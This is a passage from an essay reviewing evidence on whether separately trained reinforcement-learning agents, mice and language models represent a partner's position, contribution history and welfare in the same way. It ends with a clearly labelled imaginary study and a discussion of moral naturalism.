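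The researchers measured how much of an agent's activity reflected its partner by fitting a regression that predicted the activity of one agent's hidden units from both agents' positions. They then scrambled the partner's positions and recorded how much less of the variance in activity the regression explained. This drop is the variance that the partner's position explains beyond what the agent's own position can. It was significantly larger in the cooperative phase than in the non-cooperative phase, while the variance explained only by the agent's own position was smaller in the cooperative phase. The article plots the increase but does not give its size.

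The agents observed their partner's coordinates in both phases, so access to them cannot explain the increase. Additional training might, because both measurements came from the same 20 agents and the cooperative phase always followed 4,000 iterations of non-cooperative training. A comparison group that continued non-cooperative training for as long as the cooperative phase lasted would separate the effect of needing a partner from the effect of additional training.

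In the mice, Jiang and colleagues recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that contributes to social decisions. The share of neurons that followed the partner's position fell by 76% when the opaque divider was in place, compared with 23% for neurons that followed the animal's own position. The divider hid the partner, whereas the agents could see their partner in both phases and only the reward changed, so the two comparisons are different. A closer parallel is that the partner's position explained more of the mice's neural activity just before a successful poke than while they were drinking, when it no longer mattered where the partner was.

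### "Hold" and "proceed" units

Jiang and colleagues also looked for individual units that could guide an agent's decision to poke. A "hold" unit is more active when the agent is close to its port and the partner is far away. A "proceed" unit is more active when both are close. Each type made up a larger share of the network in the cooperative phase.

The researchers then removed up to 40 units at a time by setting their activity to zero. Removing proceed units cut total pokes by 73%. Removing hold units barely changed total pokes but increased misses, because the agents no longer held back while the partner was away. Removing either type reduced the number of correct trials. Removing random units had little effect, even when they accounted for as much of the network's variance as the hold or proceed units.

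These experiments go further than a probe because they show that the agents use the information. In the mice, Jiang and colleagues could only silence the whole region. This reduced cooperation, but they acknowledge that the causal role of specific neural representations remains to be tested.

Finding hold units in many agents is not evidence that the agents share a common code, because the researchers selected each agent's units separately, by their correlation with the same variable, much as one would fit a separate probe to each agent. The selected units could therefore be very different from one agent to another. In an invented example, the variable is how many more steps the partner needs to reach its port than the agent needs to reach its own.

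| Extra steps the partner needs | Hold unit in agent A | Hold unit in agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The number of steps the partner is behind has a correlation of 1 with A's unit and 0.77 with B's. Both could therefore count as hold units, and removing either could make its agent poke too early. But representational similarity analysis (RSA) gives the two units a score of only 0.45. A's unit encodes the exact number of steps, while B's only distinguishes a distant partner from a nearer one, so no map could recover the exact number from B's unit.

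The activity also may not represent the partner's position as such. After cooperative training, an agent's estimate of its future reward rose when the partner poked, if the agent was within two steps of its own port. In the non-cooperative phase, the estimate stayed flat. The partner's position had therefore become a good predictor of the agent's own reward, so activity that follows one will often follow the other. Landau and Keren describe this problem, in which correlation alone cannot settle what a state represents.

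### How far the mouse and agent results go

Jiang and colleagues describe a "remarkable convergence" between the mouse cortex and the artificial networks because they found the same kinds of information, and similar waiting behaviour, in both. On the ladder of claims set out earlier, this shows that many agents carry information about their partners and that the information plays a causal role within them. The article and its methods don't describe comparing geometry between two agents, or between an agent and a mouse, or testing probe transfer.

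These tests would require choosing the agents carefully, because the final agents share some of their training history. The members of each pair learned together, and after the cooperative phase the researchers trained agents with a pool of other partners to make their cooperation more general. Taking one agent from each pair before this last stage would give ten independently trained agents and 45 pairings to compare.

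The task would also need to change before it could be used to study contribution history or partner welfare. Neither agent can gain by withholding cooperation, so this is a coordination problem, not a social dilemma. Each agent can see its partner's position at every step, so it has little reason to remember what the partner did in earlier trials. Both agents receive 4 points for every correct trial, so the partner's accumulated reward closely follows the agent's own, and the two would be very hard to separate, as in a running game where both players always contribute.

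*Learning to work with others*, a dissertation from the same university, extends the nose-poke task to other architectures. It describes agents with two attention heads, components that select which parts of the input the network will use. One head came to focus on the partner and the other on the rest of the environment, without any instruction to do so. These agents generalised better to unfamiliar social situations than agents with one attention head or with a convolutional network, a standard design for processing images. The abstract reports no comparison of the architectures' internal codes, and the full text is under embargo until September 2027.

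### Activity that two agents share while they interact

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) simultaneously recorded brain activity in two freely interacting mice and looked for patterns that rose and fell together in both brains, which sounds closer to convergence.

Let X and Y be the two mice's neural activity, with one row for each moment and one column for each neuron. The method finds unit vectors u and v that maximize the covariance between Xu and Yv, then finds further pairs of vectors perpendicular to those already found. A pair counts as shared if both its covariance and its correlation exceed 97.5% of the values obtained after shifting one recording in time relative to the other. The shared pairs define the shared neural subspace, and the rest of each animal's activity belongs to its unique subspace.

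Zhang and colleagues found that about 30% of the variance in inhibitory neurons' activity lay in the shared subspace in the medial prefrontal region they studied, compared with about 5% for excitatory neurons. They found no significant shared directions when a divider kept the mice apart.

The artificial version paired an "explorer", trained to visit new tiles, with a "chaser", trained to block it by colliding with it. Each agent had its own 256-unit recurrent network and could see only part of the arena. Control agents learned in the same arena but received no reward for collisions and could not see each other. After training, the explorer and chaser had significantly more shared directions than the controls. Giving the controls a view of their partner made almost no difference, so seeing the same arena was not enough to produce shared activity.

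Zhang and colleagues then removed the ten strongest shared directions from the chaser's activity just before it chose each action. The chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of variance at random had no significant effect. The chaser therefore relied on the part of its activity that varied with the explorer's.

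However, this does not show that the chaser and explorer encode anything in the same way. Each row of X and the matching row of Y come from the same moment, but the two agents observe different things at that moment. In RSA, CKA and probe transfer, matching rows come from giving both agents the same input.

The running game shows how much the two comparisons can differ. Suppose that in each of two pairs, agents A and B play each other, choose their moves by tossing a fair coin, and have one unit each. In the first pair, A's unit stores its partner's last move and B's unit stores B's own last move. In the second pair, both units store the partner's last move. The table gives the correlation between the two units in each pair, first while the agents play each other and then when both replay the same recorded rounds from the same player's position.

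| Pair | Playing each other | Replaying the same record |
|---|---|---|
| A stores its partner's move, B stores its own | 1 | 0 |
| Both store their partner's move | 0 | 1 |

When the first pair play each other, both units hold B's last move, so they always agree, even though A is remembering its partner's move and B is remembering its own. The second pair have identical codes because each unit holds the partner's last move, but those moves are unrelated coin tosses, so the units' values are unrelated too. Zhang and colleagues' method measures the first column, but a test of convergence needs the second.

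For the same reason, one of their control results is not evidence for or against convergence. The activity of mice from different pairs did not correlate above chance. We would expect this even if every mouse had exactly the same code, because mice in different pairs were responding to different events.

Zhang and colleagues compared shared directions across partners, but only within each mouse. They identified the same neurons in two sessions in which a mouse met two different partners. The weights of the inhibitory neurons in the shared directions were more similar across the two sessions than expected by chance. A mouse may therefore use some of the same neurons for different partners, but we can't infer from this whether another mouse would use a similar code.

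The explorer and chaser are also a poor pair for testing convergence because they learned together and had different goals. A better test would replay the same observations to chasers from separate training runs and compare their responses. Researchers could restrict the comparison to each chaser's ten strongest shared directions, since the chaser in the original experiment needed those directions to follow its partner.

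### Representational similarity and cooperation in language models

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* compares separate networks on the same inputs. It covers 23 open-weight language models from eight families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models form 276 pairs, including 23 in which a model plays a copy of itself.

The researchers first gave the models 1,000 passages from Wikipedia articles and recorded each layer's activity at the last token, the final word or word fragment. For each pair of models, they computed linear CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other, then averaged the scores. The averages ranged from 0.106, for two models from the Gemma family, to 0.92. Even two copies of the same model score below 1, because the average includes comparisons between different layers. The researchers repeated the analysis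 with three other sets of text and with bias-corrected versions of CKA, and found the same trends.

Each pair then played four games:

- Word guessing: one model gives a one-word hint, and the other has to guess the secret word from the hint and its first letter.
- Public goods: each model starts with $100 and decides how much to put into a common pot in each of five rounds. The pot grows by 30% and the models split it equally.
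- Divide a dollar: both models name a share of $1 and receive what they asked for only if the two shares add up to no more than $1.
- Beauty contest: both models choose a number from 0 to 100 and score more the closer they are to two thirds of the average.

Only the public goods game is a social dilemma. Each dollar a player contributes becomes $1.30, which is split equally between the two players, so the contributor loses 35 cents and the partner gains 65. If both contribute a dollar, each gains 30 cents.

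Pairs of more similar models did better in all four games. The predicted number of correct guesses in the word game was about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. In the public goods game, the regression predicted that a player's final wealth would be 34.8% higher at a CKA of 1 than at a CKA of 0, although no pair was at either extreme. The corresponding increase was 29.9% for dividing a dollar and only 4.5% for the beauty contest, where both players' best strategy is always to choose 0.

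The regression behind these figures has the form

Yᵢⱼ = α + β × CKAᵢⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where Yᵢⱼ is the outcome when models i and j play together. The terms uᵢ and vⱼ allow for models that do well or badly with every partner, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining error. Another version pools the four games and adds controls for whether the two models are identical, belong to the same family, use the same tokenizer (the tool that divides text into tokens) or differ in size. Similarity still predicted cooperation, with a coefficient of 0.060 (p = .001), and its effect was larger than that of any of the four controls.

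The researchers standardised the outcomes and rescaled similarity to run from 0 to 1, so this coefficient corresponds to an improvement of about 0.06 standard deviations from the least to the most similar pair. This looks small, but the coefficient is hard to compare with the percentages for each game because it pools different games.

Similar models might do better only because they make similar choices, so the researchers controlled for the gap between the two models' numerical choices. Similarity remained a significant predictor in the public goods and divide-a-dollar games, but not in the beauty contest (p = .178). They did not apply this control to word guessing, which has no numerical choices.

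### Why shared training text limits the inference

Two models that learned from much of the same text are likely to process Wikipedia passages similarly. They may also have learned the same word associations, which would help one guess "elephant" when the other gives the hint "trunk". If that text describes an even split as fair, both may ask for 50 cents of the dollar. Shared training text could therefore make similarity and cooperation rise together without either causing the other.

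The regression cannot rule out an effect of shared training data. The terms uᵢ and vⱼ remove whatever a model brings to all its games, but they don't remove the effect of overlap between two models' training data, which is a property of the pair. Controlling for family removes part of that effect, since models from one developer probably share more training text, but different developers also use many of the same web pages. The researchers had no measure of overlap to include. They suggest that representational similarity may itself be a practical indicator of such hidden factors. If so, the coefficient of 0.060 might partly reflect shared training text.

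The similarity scores also cannot show whether two models represent a generous partner in the same way, because the researchers computed them while the models read encyclopedia articles, not records of play. When the researchers computed CKA separately for early, middle and late layers, similarity in the early layers had the strongest association with cooperation. They take this as a sign that a shared understanding of word meanings is important. It would be more relevant to compare the models' activity as they all read the same record of a public goods game, after removing the nuisance variables, such as the number of rounds played.

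Even with such a measurement, any agreement between language models about generosity could come from human writing, as noted earlier. Training several models of the same design on separate collections of text would reduce the overlap in their training data, but the collections would still contain many of the same human concepts.

### Direct evidence on contribution history and welfare

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared how separately trained agents encode a partner's contribution history or welfare, across seeds or architectures. There seems to be no published evidence, then, for or against a common code.

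Some studies have measured information about a partner, and others have compared separately trained agents on matched inputs. The table lists the closest examples, including some from earlier sections.

| Study | Information about a partner | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mon-Williams and colleagues | Speed at each cooking task | Probes on hidden states with a baseline |
| Jiang and colleagues | Current position | Activity in the same agents during non-cooperative and cooperative training |
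| Zhang and colleagues | Current behaviour | Simultaneous activity in two agents that had trained together |
| Huang and Rajan | None | Dynamics of 15 separately trained agents that follow an odour |
| Ricciardi and colleagues (2025) | None | Driving performance after joining parts of separately trained agents |
| *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* | None in the similarity scores | Different language models' responses to the same text |

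The study by Mon-Williams and colleagues is the closest to contribution history, because an agent has to infer a partner's speed, like its generosity, over many steps. But speed is a skill, so a slow cook is not withholding anything. The other two partner studies measured a partner's current position and behaviour, which an agent can often read from its latest observations.

Welfare is less closely related to anything in the table. None of the three partner studies was designed to give agents a reason to track a partner's accumulated reward separately from their own.

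## Interpreting agreement and disagreement

Each measurement described so far leaves some explanations open, so a study has to combine them. The imaginary study below does this for thirty agents. Its numbers are made up, and a real study could turn out quite differently.

### An imaginary study

Ten GRUs, ten LSTMs and ten transformers learn the running game separately against scripted partners. The partners differ in how often they contribute and how they react to the previous round, so a partner's record helps an agent predict what that partner will do. All thirty agents learn to contribute to partners who reciprocate and to withhold from those who don't. The agents then replay the 640 balanced histories with learning switched off. Before looking at any scores, the researchers decide to count agents as similar only if their similarity scores exceed every baseline by at least 0.15.

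They begin with linear probes. The table gives the average R² on new episodes.

| Variable | Agents | GRU | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution history (H) | Trained | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Contribution history (H) | Untrained | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Partner welfare (W) | Trained | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Partner welfare (W) | Untrained | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

A probe that receives only the latest outcome scores 0.03 for H, so the agents must have information about earlier rounds. Training made H much easier to decode from the recurrent networks. The gain was smaller for the transformers because an untrained transformer attends to all earlier rounds about equally, and the resulting average already reveals how often the partner contributed. H is still decodable from every architecture, and training helped.

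Training made no difference to W, which is unsurprising because the partners react only to the previous round. The researchers drop W from the study and draw no conclusion about whether welfare is a natural abstraction.

Next they use debiased CKA to compare geometry after removing round number and last outcome. They calibrate the scores so that 0 means no more similarity than shuffled histories would produce.

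| Pairs | Trained with partners | Trained with coin-tossing partner | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| GRU–LSTM | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GRU–transformer | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| LSTM–transformer | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Agents of the same architecture pass the test, and so do GRUs compared with LSTMs. GRUs compared with transformers exceed the higher baseline by only 0.11, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.14 when the researchers resample agents. They have something in common, but less than the study requires. Neighbour overlap between recurrent agents and transformers is 0.34 with 64 neighbours, compared with 0.17 for agents trained with a coin-tossing partner. With six neighbours, the difference disappears. The two kinds of network therefore seem to sort partners into the same broad groups but arrange them differently within each group.

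The researchers then move probes for H between agents. The table shows the average R² of the transferred probes.

| Probe moves between | Receiving agent's own probe | General linear map | Rotation or reflection | Rotation or reflection, untrained receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents of the same architecture | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| GRUs and LSTMs | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Recurrent agents and transformers | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

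The high scores under a general linear map add little to what the agents' own probes showed. The rotation works well between recurrent agents but barely beats the baseline between recurrent agents and transformers. The recurrent agents therefore encode H in the same way, including its strength relative to other variables, while the transformers encode similar information differently.

### Changing a second agent's choices

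None of these results shows that the agents use H. Linear probes often find features that play no causal role in a model, as *Line of Sight* (2025) notes in a study of models that process images and text. The ablations of "hold" and "proceed" units showed that agents can depend on information about a partner, but the researchers had to select those units separately in each agent. A cross-agent test would take a direction from one agent and use it to change the choices of another:

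1. In agent A, average the hidden states after histories with low H, and subtract the average after histories with high H. The two groups should match in round number and last outcome.
2. Convert this direction for agent B, using a map fitted on other episodes without H.
3. Add the converted direction to B's hidden state after round 50 of a new game, and measure how much less often B contributes.
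4. In a separate run, remove the direction by holding B's activity along it at its average value. If B uses the direction as A does, its choices should depend less on the partner's record, as A's do when the researchers remove the original direction.

A recurrent agent carries the change forward by itself, but a transformer has no persistent state, so the researchers have to add the direction again in every round.

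*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) provides a good template. For each word, they calculated the direction in a language model's hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words, then used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. They compared 56 ordered pairs of models from different families.

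Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, so Murphy and Brostow measured the effects on about 2,500 other words. In late layers, the effects of a rotated direction had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own direction. The best linear map reached 0.78. A rotation fitted to mismatched words gave a correlation no higher than zero.

They also found that a rotation can look more successful than it is if it is compared only with the best linear map. When directions were transferred between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text, rotated directions had about 84% of the effect of linearly mapped ones, but only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. Some other image models had activations similar to those of language models but showed no such agreement in causal effects, so causal agreement has to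 be tested by intervening on the models.

In the imaginary study, the researchers take the direction from a recurrent agent and obtain these average changes in the probability of contributing:

| Direction added to the second agent | Recurrent agent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | −0.43 | −0.41 |
| First agent's, general linear map | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| First agent's, rotation or reflection | −0.34 | −0.11 |
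| First agent's, map fitted to mismatched histories | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Changing H along the agents' own directions changes their choices, so all the agents use H. The recurrent agents use a shared code for it, since a rotated direction has about 80% of the effect of the agent's own direction.

This test is easier to pass with a small agent than with a language model. The agent has only two actions, so any direction that pushes its output towards withholding will look successful, even if it has nothing to do with the partner. To rule this out, the researchers could compare the effect with that of a real betrayal. If the agent forgets old contributions at λ = 0.97, a false memory of a selfish partner should lose half its strength in about 23 rounds. Its effect should also vary between situations as a real betrayal's does.

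The effect of an intervention also depends on its strength and sign. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model's probability of cooperating was 0.376 without intervention. Adding a direction at strength 10 raised it to 0.818, and adding it at strength −5 lowered it to 0.005. At −20 the model produced garbled text. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that adding an "altruism" direction made a model more generous, but subtracting it had weaker and less consistent effects. It's therefore worth testing several strengths in both directions.

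Another option is to replace part of an agent's activity with values recorded in a different situation. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how much of a sum to give another. The researchers copied selected features between runs with a generous prompt and runs with a selfish one to test whether those features affect how much a model gives. In the running game, the values could come from a recording made with a selfish partner, which would keep each value within the agent's normal range.

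Researchers have also moved such directions between language models. For example, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes mapping a direction from one model to another and subtracting it to reduce toxic output. The missing experiment would transfer a direction that encodes a variable about a partner, using agents that did not learn from human text.

### Retraining under different conditions

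So far, all the agents in the imaginary study have had the same payoffs, partners and learning algorithm. The researchers now train three new groups of ten GRUs, each with one of these changed, and compare them with the original GRUs. Similarity is 0.55 with SODE's payoffs and 0.57 with PPO, but only 0.31 with partners that react to their accumulated reward. The baseline is 0.27, so the last group fails the test.

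This failure could mean that the code for H is specific to one set of partners. However, H is also harder to decode from the third group (R² = 0.44), and giving these agents H as an extra input does not increase their reward. They appear to have little use for H, so their failure to share the code is weak evidence against a natural abstraction. Overall, the result fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis, since the agreement is limited to gated recurrent networks under similar pressures.

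Other combinations of results would support different conclusions.

| Result | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| H is decodable from every agent, but their geometry is no more similar than chance | The agents hold similar information in different forms | Whether a map chosen in advance connects their codes |
| Agents agree across seeds but not architectures | A common solution that depends on the network's design | Whether the other architectures use H at all |
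| Agents trained without partners agree just as much | Inputs, payoffs or network design are enough to produce the agreement | Whether the agents trained with partners share anything further |
| Agreement vanishes when payoffs change | A summary suited to one game, such as expected reward | Whether H is still useful under the new payoffs |
| Agreement survives changed payoffs, partners and algorithms | A natural abstraction, at least for this family of games | Whether people use the same variable |

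The third result is a realistic possibility. Mon-Williams and colleagues compared three groups of agents in their cooking game. The first trained with varied partners and could assign them tasks, the second trained with a single partner, and the third trained with varied partners but could not influence them. Probes for a new partner's speed improved during the episode in all three groups, and worked best in the first group and worst in the third. Even agents that had trained with only one partner picked up information about others, so finding such information does not prove that an agent learned it by dealing with different partners. The order of the groups also suggests that having a use for the information matters more than meeting varied partners.

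### Rival explanations of agreement

Agents could represent their partners in the same way because they receive the same inputs. Training with a coin-tossing partner tests part of this explanation. Researchers could test it further by training some agents on the players' moves and others only on their own rewards. Each outcome of a round gives the agent a different reward, so both groups would receive the same information in different formats. Any representation the two groups shared could not then come from a common input format.

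Agents can cooperate using surprisingly indirect information about their partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained "blind" agents that could not see their partner and had to judge its competence from their own experiences in the kitchen. These agents averaged 9.43 soups, compared with 5.8 for blind agents that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. Future work could test whether blind and sighted agents represent a partner's competence in the same way.

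The agents may instead represent their own reward, and their partner only indirectly. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) shows that an agent can often do well in social dilemmas by looking only at its own past rewards. Such an agent cooperates with cooperators and avoids exploitation by defectors, so we can't infer from reciprocal behaviour that an agent represents its partner separately.

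To separate the two variables, researchers could train agents with ordinary payoffs in some episodes and triple payoffs in others. This wouldn't change the best strategy, but it would change how reward relates to generosity. An agent that always contributes would earn 1 per round both from a partner who always contributes at ordinary stakes and from one who contributes two times in three at triple stakes. If the agents group these two partners together, they are probably tracking reward. If they group each with equally generous partners at other stakes, H is the better explanation.

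Agents might also agree because they behave in the same way. Shi and colleagues analyse this for the task in which agents choose between branches S and E. If an agent's representation always adapts fully to its current policy, two runs end up with the same pattern of overlaps only if they reach the same policy. With a probability q of reaching one policy and 1 − q of reaching the other, two runs agree with probability

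q² + (1 − q)²

which is only 0.5 if both policies are equally likely. A study could therefore find perfect agreement among cooperators without learning anything about agents in general.

Training agents that need the same information but act on it differently would test this. Suppose some partners always contribute, some never do, and some reciprocate. A self-interested agent will learn to exploit partners who always contribute. Other agents could be averse to unequal rewards, like those of Hughes and colleagues, and lose β times the amount by which their reward exceeds their partner's. Withholding from a contributor then gives such an agent 2 − 3β in that round, while contributing gives it 1, so it does better in that round by contributing if β is above ⅓. Both kinds of agent have to work out which kind of partner they have. If they share a code for the partner's record but respond to it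 differently, identical behaviour cannot explain the shared code.

### What disagreement would show

A low similarity score is evidence against a shared geometry, but the agents may still hold the same information or behave identically. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) described all the sets of weights that solve a task equally well in networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearities. Most of these solutions place hardly any restriction on the hidden states. In a simulation with a nonlinear network, the researchers rearranged the hidden states for 1,024 images of handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants without changing how the network classified any of its training images.

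They then looked for a condition that would force networks to adopt similar representations. In the linear networks, the solutions that best withstood random changes to their weights all had the same pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data determined. Doing well on new data or coping with noisy inputs was not enough. When agents disagree, researchers could therefore add noise to the weights during training and compare the agents again. If the agents then agreed, the original disagreement probably arose because the task did not fully determine the representation. If they still disagreed, it would be more plausible that the game allows several equally robust ways to represent a partner. The proof does not cover recurrent agents, so researchers would need to test by experiment whether weight noise has the same effect on them.

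Disagreement can also arise because agents retain different irrelevant details. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes this point by treating representational similarity as a demanding kind of functional similarity, where the task is to reconstruct the entire input. Two agents can both keep everything they need to predict a partner but discard different details about how the rounds unfolded.

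This can make a linear map work in only one direction. In the simulations by Braun and colleagues, hidden states that included irrelevant inputs predicted more economical ones well, but the reverse predictions were poor. These differences mattered more than whether the networks computed the same function. In the running game, the hidden states of an agent that remembers every move could therefore predict those of an agent that stores only H, but not the other way round.

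What we can conclude from a failed rotation depends on the architecture. Murphy and Brostow point out that modern transformers rescale their hidden states before each layer reads them. The next layer can then compensate for a rotation or a change of overall scale, but not for stretching in one direction, so the angles between directions are not arbitrary. If an output layer reads the hidden state linearly without rescaling it, it can also compensate for stretching. If a rotation fails but a general linear map works for both probes and interventions, the safest conclusion is that the agents use similar information with different geometry.

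Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer can explain the difference. That exception matters here because two agents could share a representation of their partner and differ only in whether they reward generosity or exploit it.

### From a shared variable to a moral concept

Even if every agent encoded H and W in the same way, whatever its design or training, this would not show that the agents care about their partners, because the same information is useful to an agent that exploits its partner.

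Suppose half of the partners always contribute and the other half play tit-for-tat. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always contributes earns 100. An agent that always withholds earns 200 from partners that always contribute and 2 from those playing tit-for-tat, for an average of 101. An exploiter can do better by using its partner's record. It withholds in round 1 and contributes in round 2. If the partner withheld in round 2, it is playing tit-for-tat, so the exploiter contributes from then on and earns 99 in total. If the partner contributed in round 2, the exploiter withholds for the rest of the episode and earns 199. The exploiter averages 149, while a partner that always contributes ends up with −98.

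An exploiter can also benefit from tracking its partner's welfare, even if it does so only to find out how much it can take. Suppose a partner contributes until W falls below −1.5 (with δ = 0.5) and then stops for good. An agent that always withholds earns 6 before the contributions stop. One that tracks W can repeatedly withhold twice and then contribute once, earning 5 every three rounds for as long as the game lasts.

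H and W are also much simpler than the moral concepts they resemble. For example, a partner might contribute three times and then withhold twice. Most people would probably see this as an unprovoked betrayal if the agent had contributed throughout, but as an understandable response if the agent had withheld in rounds 2 and 3. H is the same in both cases. Peysakhovich and Lerer similarly argue that agents need to understand the intentions behind an action as well as its consequences. W is also limited as a measure of harm. It can fall because the agent took advantage of the partner or because the partner chose to be generous, but judging harm usually depends on who caused the loss and what would have happened otherwise.

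A moral naturalist could reply that this gap is one of complexity, not kind. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd argues that goodness consists of a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, together with the mechanisms that make them support one another. On this view, moral properties are patterns in the world, and a learner could discover them the way it discovers other patterns. The exploiter is not a counterexample to this view, because Boyd accepts that someone could recognise what is good without being moved by it.

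If Boyd is right, we could learn something about the components of morality from evidence that very different agents represent contribution and welfare in the same way. That evidence would not show that the agents had found the whole pattern, which also includes how cooperation, trust and welfare sustain one another over time. An opponent of naturalism can add that even the complete pattern would leave open whether we ought to promote it, and comparing agents cannot settle whether that objection is right.

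Comparing agents with people would at least test whether the agents' variables correspond to concepts that people use. Researchers could show people the same recorded histories and ask how generous, fair or badly treated each partner was. They could then compare the differences between these ratings with the agents' distances, controlling for H, W and the agent's reward. The agreement between people would serve as an upper reference. The most useful histories would be those in which the moral judgement differs from what the simple variable would suggest, such as the betrayal and the retaliation above. If agents separated these cases as people do, even after the controls, they would have something closer to a concept of fairness. H and W would be enough to explain the match if it disappeared after the controls.

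Agreement with people would also have rival explanations. People live in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals and depend on one another's cooperation, so their moral concepts may also be products of particular pressures. Comparing people from different societies would show how much those concepts vary. Landau and Keren's argument implies that we could interpret a match with human ratings of fairness only if we also knew what the agents do with the state when a partner treats them unfairly.
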